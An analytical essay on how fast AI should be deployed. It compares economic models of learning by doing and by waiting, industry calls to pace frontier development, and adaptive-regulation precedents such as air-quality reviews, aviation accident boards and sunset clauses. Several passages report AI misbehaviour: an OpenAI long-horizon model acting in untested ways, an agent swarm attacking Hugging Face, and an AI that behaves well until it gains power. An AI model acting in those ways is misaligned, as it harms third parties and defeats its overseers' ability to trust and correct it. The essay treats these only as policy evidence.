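The theoretical result assumes that a sandbox is informative, and how informative it is depends on the harm. A sandbox could plausibly show that a lending program misjudges certain applicants, but it could hardly show what happens to borrowers when every bank uses the same program, or to schools when every student has a chatbot. Those effects are what make learning by doing attractive, and they appear only at scale, when AI is hardest to withdraw.

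### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each before the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a single leap, which is why it held back GPT-2, an early language model, at first. It now expects continuous progress and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI also believes deployment gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

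This reasoning depends on the assumption of continuity between systems, as OpenAI more or less acknowledges. If a new system differs sharply from the last, experience with earlier ones may be a poor guide, and the company accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It also says that a future model's risks may become unacceptable relative to its benefits. In that case it might keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had helped develop.

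OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that, during limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods showed unwanted behavior that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior and that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

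OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the episode is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing models widely. OpenAI found the failures when almost no one had access and it was monitoring use closely, and having so few users made it easy to pause access. We would expect this if careful trials reveal far more per user than general release does.

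### Slow diffusion and resilience

Correcting harms as they appear works only if the corrections come before the harms spread too far. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will generally be time, because a new technology takes decades to spread through an economy even when its inventors make rapid progress. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, and the gains came only after owners had redesigned their factories around it. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

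They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes matter most. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could expand on the last. If dangerous uses of AI generally spread this way, adoption will start low and rise gradually without any order from a regulator, and early harms will appear while most of the economy can still do without the technology. Regulators can then respond as they did to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. After that crash, they introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers.

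Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can determine AI's risks before deployment, so they make resilience their main policy. A resilient society prepares to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They expect such measures to help however AI develops. They think open models and wide access to AI for defenders would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these policies more cautiously and be ready to change course.

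In the two-period model, resilience lowers the damage, *d*. Halving it from 4 to 2 raises the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.5 if the planner learns nothing, and from 0.39 to 0.66 if the planner learns by doing and can reverse adoption. In this example, halving the damage raises the cutoff more than learning does. Gans points out that resilience and learning are partly substitutes, since discovering a harm quickly matters less when it will do little damage. He would also fund alternative AI designs, so that a regulator that finds a serious fault in the dominant design has something to replace it with.

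Slow diffusion doesn't protect against people who set out to do harm because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to redesign a factory or retrain a workforce first. They rely instead on defenders being able to keep up with misuse. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Software that finds security flaws on a scale no human can match has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to protect their own systems.

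That history includes a period in which teenagers could knock major websites offline, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended systems, and describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. This is a problem for their position, because correcting harms depends on governments acting. They respond that restricting powerful models would be more burdensome and less effective than building resilience. Restrictions might work for a few months before other developers caught up, and making them last would require increasing control over what researchers may build and publish. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving defenders early access could help.

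Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that regulators would be too late if adoption were fast enough. In 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they recommended tracking how quickly people adopt new applications. Their confidence in correction therefore depends on something observable, and tracking it could show that they are wrong while there is still time to do something else.

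### Harms that society survives

Gans says the concerns he considers, such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, resemble those people had about earlier information technology. The summary in *Economic Policy* also describes the debate as being about non-existential risks. Critics who fear a catastrophe can therefore accept the whole model and still object that it deals with a different problem.

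The model is still useful when the potential harm is very large. If *d* is 4,000 and adoption is reversible, learning by doing nearly doubles the risk the planner will accept, raising the cutoff from 0.00025 to about 0.00047. But the planner still refuses any system with more than about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being harmful. Someone who applied the model to extreme harms would therefore need strong evidence of safety before the first wide release, and under the model's assumptions, none is available until people use the system. Gans's later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), also finds that the best regulation depends critically on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

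The model is least helpful when damage continues after the planner withdraws the AI. Reversible adoption means the planner can stop the harm in the second period. If the damage from full adoption continues anyway, full adoption is worth 1.9 × (1 − 4µ), the same as if the planner had learned nothing. If the first harm kills everyone, there is no second period in which to use what the planner learned.

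Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent) as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They argue that an organization would trust a system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in lesser ones. For example, a robot that was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them would not be given more responsible work. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would still earn that trust, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

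Regulators can't always set one pace of release for familiar harms and another for extreme ones, because the same general-purpose model may pose both risks. If they delay a model for fear of a catastrophe, they also delay learning how it affects schools and jobs. Allowing its release would let them find out, but would also mean accepting whatever chance of catastrophe comes with it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can ease this conflict by allowing ordinary uses and blocking dangerous ones, if it knows which uses are dangerous.

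## The case for slowing AI while evidence accumulates

Supporters of a slowdown also want evidence, but they expect to get much of it by waiting. They would therefore give up some of AI's benefits to reduce the chance of adopting a harmful system that is hard to remove.

### Adoption one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman model this view using an economy with many sectors. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector that has switched would be better off going back, but each has some probability of being stuck. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

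In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it happens, so every year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one. Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that it would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

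In that example, a planner who cares about average outcomes should let a sector switch once

*N* − *O* > µλη × [*O*/(ρ − *o*) + (δ − 1) × *N*/(ρ − *n*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technology, and *n* and *o* are the rates at which those outputs grow. The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate and η is the probability of being stuck. Their product is the yearly chance of being stuck with a harmful technology, which starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The bracket is the loss in that case. The sector can no longer produce the old output and suffers damage of δ times the new output. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate ρ minus its growth rate gives its discounted total over the whole future.

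Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year, that the discount rate is 4%, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula gives these dates:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
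|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption is gradual because the least harmful sectors can switch while the risk is still considerable, and the others have to wait. It also speeds up over time. In the first column, half the sectors switch over 17 years and the other half over the next eight. The expected loss is proportional to µ, so halving a small µ roughly doubles the damage the planner can tolerate. Later halvings therefore admit many more sectors than early ones. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology, and not in how much harm it does there, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

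### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

In the table, the planner starts adopting the faster-improving technology earlier but takes 16 years longer to extend it to every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower spread. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the harm in a stuck sector grows as the technology improves. And when the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, a delay of a few years loses little of their value.

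The first reason follows from the formula. At 2.6% growth, the lifetime loss in a stuck sector includes about 71 times the yearly net damage, because 1/(0.04 − 0.026) is about 71. The multiple rises to 500 at 3.8% growth.

That second figure is so large because 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate. If the discount rate is 5%, every sector has switched by about year 36 with the slower technology and by about year 32 with the faster one, so faster progress no longer delays full adoption in this example. The mechanism still operates, but policymakers shouldn't treat "faster progress calls for slower adoption" as a general law.

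The dates also depend heavily on the initial probability. If it is 2% instead of 20%, full adoption of the slower technology takes about 14 years rather than 43. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the model's parameters are very uncertain. They chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

The model also assumes that society learns only by waiting. In the first column, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet the planner's estimate of the danger falls from 20% to 9%. The evidence for that drop must come from outside the model, for example from laboratory research or small trials. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification and note that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is fully adopted. If people can't recognize them that early, Gans's model of learning by doing fits better.

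### Why firms move too fast

A firm decides when to switch by a similar calculation, but it counts only the damage that falls on itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count the square root of the social damage, so a firm that would do damage of four times its output acts as if the damage were only twice its output. With the slower technology, all firms in this example have switched by about year 31, which is 12 years earlier than they should.

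Firms may also switch to AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so the sector that should switch last might switch first.

A tax in each sector could correct both problems if it equaled the expected damage that firms ignore. The tax would shrink toward zero over time only if the chance of disaster fell faster than the technology grew. But the regulator would have to know the expected damage in every sector, and a single tax for all sectors can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. A cruder remedy is to ban the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is always better than leaving firms alone. They call this kind of ban a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means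 a supervised trial.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful, and it can never scale back down. Gathering some evidence may take both scale and time, for example when a side effect appears only after years of use.

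The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is also more eager to scale up than society is, because it captures a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm. The regulator responds with an adaptive speed limit. In each period, it caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and it adjusts the cap as its own evidence arrives. The firm may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing if it stays below it.

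A three-period example with invented numbers shows how this works. A developer can run an AI system at a scale of 0, 1 or 10. Each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 per period if the system is safe and a loss of 8 if it is harmful, and the regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%. If the system is harmful, the regulator has a 60% chance of finding out in each period at scale 1. At scale 0, where only researchers use the system, the chance is 20%. The best caps are these:

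| What the regulator has seen | Chance of harm | Expected gain per unit of scale | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1: nothing yet | 20% | −0.80 | 1 |
| Period 2: one quiet period | 9% | 0.18 | 1 |
| Period 3: two quiet periods | 4% | 0.65 | 10 |
| Any period: harm found | 100% | −8 | No increase |

In the first period, the regulator accepts an expected loss because limited use produces evidence. In the second, it expects a gain from every unit of scale but still keeps the cap at 1. Raising the cap to 10 immediately would be worth 3.6 over the two remaining periods, while waiting for one more quiet period would be worth 5.9.

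The whole plan is worth about 2.5 to society on average, while a permanent ban is worth nothing and going straight to a scale of 10 loses 24. A developer that bore only an eighth of the harm would go straight to 10 if nobody stopped it. Under the cap, it goes only as far as the regulator allows, so society gets the 2.5. If the developer knows from the start whether the system is harmful, the value to society rises to 9.6, because the developer would lose by running a harmful system and so stays at 0 when the system is harmful.

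Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalizes this result. No other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case outcome than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests depart from society's in the direction they assume. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit guarantees at least that much, because a firm this keen to scale up stops below the cap only for reasons that society would share.

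The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A regulator that had promised to hold the scale at 1 for all three periods would want to break the promise after two quiet periods. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other rules can offer the same guarantee by adding payments that encourage the firm to move up towards the same cap. But the regulator would later want to change those payments, since a firm with bad news should feel free to stop early.

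Both theorems assume that the regulator can observe the technology's scale, can enforce the cap, and keeps receiving evidence of its own. If the developer in the example hid every sign of harm and the regulator took the absence of such signs as evidence of safety, the same sequence of caps would lose 9.6 on average.

The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the regulator's own probabilities. If the regulator in the example put the initial chance of harm at 5%, it would set the cap at 10 from the start, and at 30%, it would never allow the system. An adaptive speed limit therefore protects society against a firm's private knowledge and motives, but people who disagree about the danger will still disagree about the cap.

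### From a pause to pacing

In 2023, a number of prominent people signed the best-known early call for a slowdown, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute that asked for a pause in "giant AI experiments." The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only when confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. A few months later, Acemoglu and Lensman interpreted such calls as partly meant to allow more time to identify dangers and write suitable regulations.

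In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the letter was premature. They wrote that more powerful systems had "not caused significant harm" and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This was before anyone knew about the incidents of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so their claim about harm may still be true. But the attack was a reason to expect worse from a more capable swarm.

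On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a stop or a pause. Slowing down would give time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

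Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

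His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

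### What the time is for

A pause produces evidence only if someone does research during it. In the three-period example, suppose the regulator keeps the scale at 0 for two periods and then allows 10 if no harm has appeared. This is better than a permanent ban only if researchers have more than about a 29% chance of catching a harmful system in each period. With the 20% chance assumed above, the plan loses 2.2. If the chance were 60%, as it is with limited use, the plan would be worth 5.4, more than twice the value of the gradual plan.

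Amodei objects to the 2023 pause, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: better operations inside companies, alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing.

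If Amodei is right, the value of waiting depends on how advanced the technology already is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this, since a year at a larger scale may reveal more than a year at a smaller one. But the argument can always justify one more step, because next year's models will presumably be better research subjects than this year's. Somebody has to decide when the danger of building them outweighs what researchers would learn.

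A slowdown could also give people time to take precautions, such as the tighter security around biological laboratories that the blog Noahpinion mentions. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include such measures by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, though less readily at larger scale. A pause could then be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about the danger, as long as people used it to reduce the harm.

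In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. He suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

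Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a wait of 14 days per model generation absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate the takeoff of self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because companies could keep using older models for the same research during each wait.

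A fixed wait also differs from the cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which stays in place when the evidence is bad. After 14 days, Anthropic may proceed whatever it has found, unless another rule stops it. Amodei's outline contains such rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would let the government block models that fail safety tests and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will be, so official approval could make dangerous work look respectable. If they are right, the regulator's evidence is too poor for an adaptive cap, and a longer wait would help only if researchers used it to develop better tests.

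The regulator must also be able to observe what it caps. Governments can hold back a public release. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made two Anthropic models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials examined its capabilities. Use inside a company, where recursive self-improvement happens, is much harder to observe. Embedded evaluators are meant to observe it, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

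### Rivals who continue

If one company slows down, its competitors may overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this dilemma among the leading companies, where each might prefer that all of them slow down but none can risk doing it alone. The economic models offer little help with this problem, since Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm and one regulator, and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner controls the whole economy.

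The objection is more serious for some harms than for others. If each company's products cause separate harm, as with chatbots that mislead their users, one cautious company reduces the total even if others carry on, except where its customers switch to them. If the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced, a company that gives up the lead prevents very little. Amodei worries mainly about this second kind of danger, so his plan relies on coordination after the first step.

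An earlier proposal for voluntary speed limits shows how hard it is to slow AI development without coordination. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. The exception is reasonable for any one company, but if several companies each regarded a rival as less cautious, none of them would be bound. Outside evaluators could help by checking whether those rivals are in fact less cautious.

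Governments face the same problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

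Amodei proposes slowing down by less than the American lead over China, and protecting that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making models harder to steal. He still rejects a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. His proposal is a fair reply to the claim that any slowdown would let China win. It also limits how much time a slowdown can provide, because once the lead is used up, slowing further would require China's agreement.

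## The case for rules that schedule their own revision

In economic models of gradual adoption, the regulator changes its cap as soon as it learns something new. Real regulators seldom do this, because they have new rules to write and nobody makes them revisit the old ones. Supporters of planned adaptive regulation want legislators to write the date of the next decision into the law and fund the collection of evidence for it. The first rule can be loose or strict, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on this approach.

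### What the working programs share

McCray and colleagues surveyed 32 initiatives and counted five as planned adaptation. These five programs cover air pollutants, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. More than half of the 32 failed the first check, which required that an initiative had been carried out and dealt with the substance of a rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept one.

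All five programs assign different people to assess the evidence and to change the rule. In four of them, the regulator works with the National Academy of Sciences, which doesn't let the agencies that pay for its studies control the results. This separation makes it harder for an agency to conclude that the evidence supports whatever it already wanted to do.

The agencies generally did not ask for scheduled reviews. Congress, for example, added the five-year air-quality reviews to the Clean Air Act as a last-minute detail. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules. A rule that may soon be softened is also hard to enforce.

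Industry and public-interest groups don't demand reviews, which is more surprising because both spend heavily on fighting new rules in court. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect to be at a disadvantage each time a question is reopened. If so, planned revision of AI rules will have few natural supporters.

McCray and colleagues also argue that scheduled reviews lead to more evidence. Once an agency presents a rule as settled, researchers have little reason to study it and funders have little reason to pay them. If a review is scheduled, both groups know when new results will matter. But scheduled reviews need funding. Scientists used to review the human nutrition standards about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided core funding until 1995, and since then the organizers have had to find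 sponsors for each review separately, including nine for the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium.

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, found that three American agencies often revised their rules voluntarily, partly because affected groups pressed them to. This weakens the case for scheduling reviews of every rule. With AI, though, developers would usually have the most staff and information to press for changes. A fixed schedule would at least make the agency review a rule when nobody powerful had complained.

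### Automatic and discretionary revision

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener give the most general account of these choices in "Adaptive Regulation", a working paper that Wiener presented at a Harvard seminar in February 2019. They treat periodic review as one of several ways to learn, alongside experiments, responses to crises and the staged licensing of drugs. They also consider whether a rule should change automatically or at someone's discretion.

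An automatic rule changes according to a formula, as when American income-tax brackets rise with inflation every year without a vote in Congress. Such a rule changes on time even if officials are busy or lobbyists object, and firms can work out in advance what it will require. But its drafters must know which measurement will matter and how the rule should respond to it. If Congress had written a formula for particulate pollution in 1970, it would probably have used the total weight of particles in the air. The limit might then have moved up and down for decades without anyone singling out the smallest particles, which turned out to do the most harm.

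An AI law could have the same problem. A formula could raise a computing-power threshold each year as chips improved, but it wouldn't correct for computing power becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Schrepel makes a similar criticism of eight European digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024. They contain many review clauses and powers to amend details, but he thinks they are still based on the assumption that technology will develop predictably. Kolt and colleagues lean towards open-ended standards that give regulators discretion and don't specify in advance what information regulators need before acting.

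Discretion lets a regulator ask new questions, but it also lets the regulator do nothing. The Clean Air Act combines the two approaches by fixing the date of each review and leaving the outcome open. Many American laws don't fix a date. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists 47 statutory provisions for periodic review. Of these, 23 set an interval of one to eight years, 23 leave the timing to the agency with phrases such as "from time to time", and one lets a state governor request a review.

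Automatic rules are also easier to game. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms facing rules precise enough for a computer to apply. Compared with fixed rules, rules that updated themselves reduced formal violations by 0.048 on the simulation's scale but consumer harm by only 0.008. They had no clear effect on how much conduct sat right at the legal boundary, and the simulated firms and rules kept adapting to each other in a cycle. A version designed to resist gaming reduced consumer harm by 0.025. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't show how real firms would behave. Still, it seems sensible to follow the paper's advice that a firm crossing a preset line should normally face a review or an audit rather than automatic liability.

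Regulators can also reduce gaming by relying on their own evidence, as they do under the caps in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). A firm can't loosen those caps just by submitting a favorable report.

### The costs of revising rules

The first drawback of revision is the monitoring it requires. Bennear and Wiener point out that agencies have to collect and analyze data for each review, and that a federal paperwork law limits what they can ask firms to provide. An agency may even leave data collection out of a new rule because reporting counts as a cost in the rule's cost-benefit analysis. The second drawback is instability, and the people it harms may not be the ones who gain from a better rule.

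These costs affect how often to hold reviews. Suppose that the yearly loss from an outdated rule grows by $10 million for each year since its last review, and that a review costs $125 million, including the disruption to firms. (These figures are invented.) If reviews take place every *T* years, the average yearly cost in millions of dollars is

125/*T* + 5*T*

The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the average loss from being out of date. The total is lowest at *T* = 5, at $50 million a year. If the rule goes out of date 25 times as fast, the best interval falls to one year. Keeping the five-year interval would then cost $650 million a year, against $250 million with annual reviews. A rule about AI could plausibly go out of date this much faster than one about air pollution, though Bennear and Wiener say researchers have hardly studied how often rules should be reviewed.

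Frequent reviews also worsen a third problem, which is that firms may behave strategically before a review, for example by putting off compliance in the hope that the regulator will relax the rule. Suppose a rule requires a developer to spend $50 million on security, and the developer pays fines of $8 million a year until it does. If the review is five years away, holding out costs $40 million in fines, plus the $50 million if the rule survives. Ignoring interest, holding out saves money on average only if the chance of repeal is above 80%. If the review is a year away, the chance need only be above 16%. A regulator that reviews AI rules every year would therefore need larger fines to deter delay than one that reviews them every five years.

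Reviews can also make a rule easier to pass. Bennear and Wiener suggest that opponents may accept a rule more readily if they know they'll have another chance to argue against it. This could matter a great deal for AI, where people disagree so much about the risks that the alternative may be no rule.

### Fifty years of air-quality reviews

The air-quality reviews are the longest-running test of scheduled revision. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepare a plan for the review, a summary of research for the outside committee of scientists, an estimate of how many people the pollutant harms at different concentrations, and a paper on the policy options. Members of the public comment during the review, and the head of the agency then keeps or changes the standard through the ordinary federal rulemaking process.

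The Clean Air Act requires the agency to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that this bars it from considering cost in these decisions. So each review has a fairly narrow subject, and outsiders can judge the result against a clear standard.

The first review of the particulate standard was due by the end of 1980. These are the decisions the agency has made since then:

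| Year of decision | Years since the last one | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | Limits cover particles under 10 micrometers instead of all sizes |
| 1997 | 10 | New limits for particles under 2.5 micrometers |
| 2006 | 9 | Daily limit for these falls from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic meter |
| 2012 | 6 | Yearly limit falls from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | 8 | None |
| 2024 | 3 | Yearly limit falls from 12 to 9 |

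The agency missed the deadline every time except the last, when a new administration chose to reopen the previous decision early. Its record with lead was worse. The agency set a standard in 1978 and first changed it in 2008, after environmental groups sued. The new limit was ten times stricter. The agency has also struggled with a separate group of toxic pollutants, whose standards it must review every eight years. Bennear and Wiener report that it issued a standard for paper mills in 1998 and revised it in 2012.

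Even so, the deadlines were useful because they let people outside the agency sue it. Some other review requirements are much weaker. Federal wildlife agencies are supposed to review each endangered species every five years, but they say that missing a review doesn't affect the species' protection. The renewable fuels law calls for periodic reviews but sets no interval, and it refers to a subsection that doesn't exist.

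The reviews cover rules that matter a great deal to human health. According to figures that McCray and colleagues cite, the Clean Air Act accounts for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and particulate control accounts for about 90% of that. These figures don't measure how much of the benefit came from the reviews. McCray and colleagues think that without the reviews, the agency might have been slower to shift its attention to smaller particles, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

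The outcome of a scheduled review also depends on who is in office and whom they choose as advisers. Before the 2020 decision, the head of the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists that advised the scientific committee on particulates. The agency's staff concluded that the evidence could support a lower limit, but he kept the old one. His successor lowered it in 2024 after considering much of the same research.

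### Accident investigation in aviation

Air safety relies on investigators who are ready before an accident happens. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps teams on call to find the cause of every civil aviation accident. It then sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and writes the rules.

Congress separated the accident investigation board from the FAA after the FAA failed to act on a warning. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Ontario, but the pilots landed and everyone survived. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA did not order them and left the manufacturer to arrange repairs with the airlines. In 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed in much the same way near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The board had belonged to the same government department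 as the FAA. A law passed after the crash made the board independent, and FAA staff now take no part when it decides the probable cause of an accident.

The board cannot change rules. Its influence comes from its reputation and from publicity, including its "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements. McCray and colleagues cite a congressional report which found that the board had made well over 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and that the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of them.

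The board also collects data on near misses, so that it can learn without waiting for a crash. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Then an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA had these records, but nobody had used them to move the helicopter route.

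An investigator of AI accidents would need similar independence and a legal right to see a developer's records. Aviation also has an advantage that no law can supply, since a crash destroys one or two aircraft and what investigators learn can make thousands of similar ones safer. Learning from accidents this way works for AI when the accidents are small and resemble the ones that might follow, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

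### Sunset clauses

If a regulator misses a review, the old rule stays in force. Under a sunset clause, inaction ends the rule instead.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that laws with expiry dates suit newly recognized risks. Lawmakers know least about a risk when they first respond to it, and they may overreact to a recent disaster. A temporary law lets them act immediately and decide again later with better information. It also moves some power from the present legislature to a future one, and makes supporters do the political work of passing the law more than once.

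In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás makes the related argument that temporary laws can be compatible with legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know what the law requires of them. She also distinguishes a simple sunset clause, which only sets an expiry date, from an experimental law, which applies for a limited time to some people or places so that evaluators can compare them with the rest.

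American surveillance law shows what can happen when lawmakers have a deadline but little evidence. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government new powers after the September 11 attacks, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the others, section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress extended it seven times between 2005 and 2011, and many members who voted for the extensions didn't know that the government was secretly using it to collect the phone records of almost everyone in the country.

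Edward Snowden revealed the program in June 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. When Section 215 was due to expire again on June 1, 2015, its supporters could no longer get a simple extension. They let it lapse for a day, then accepted a law that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, but only after the leak had supplied the evidence. Congress let the revised power lapse in 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a new version.

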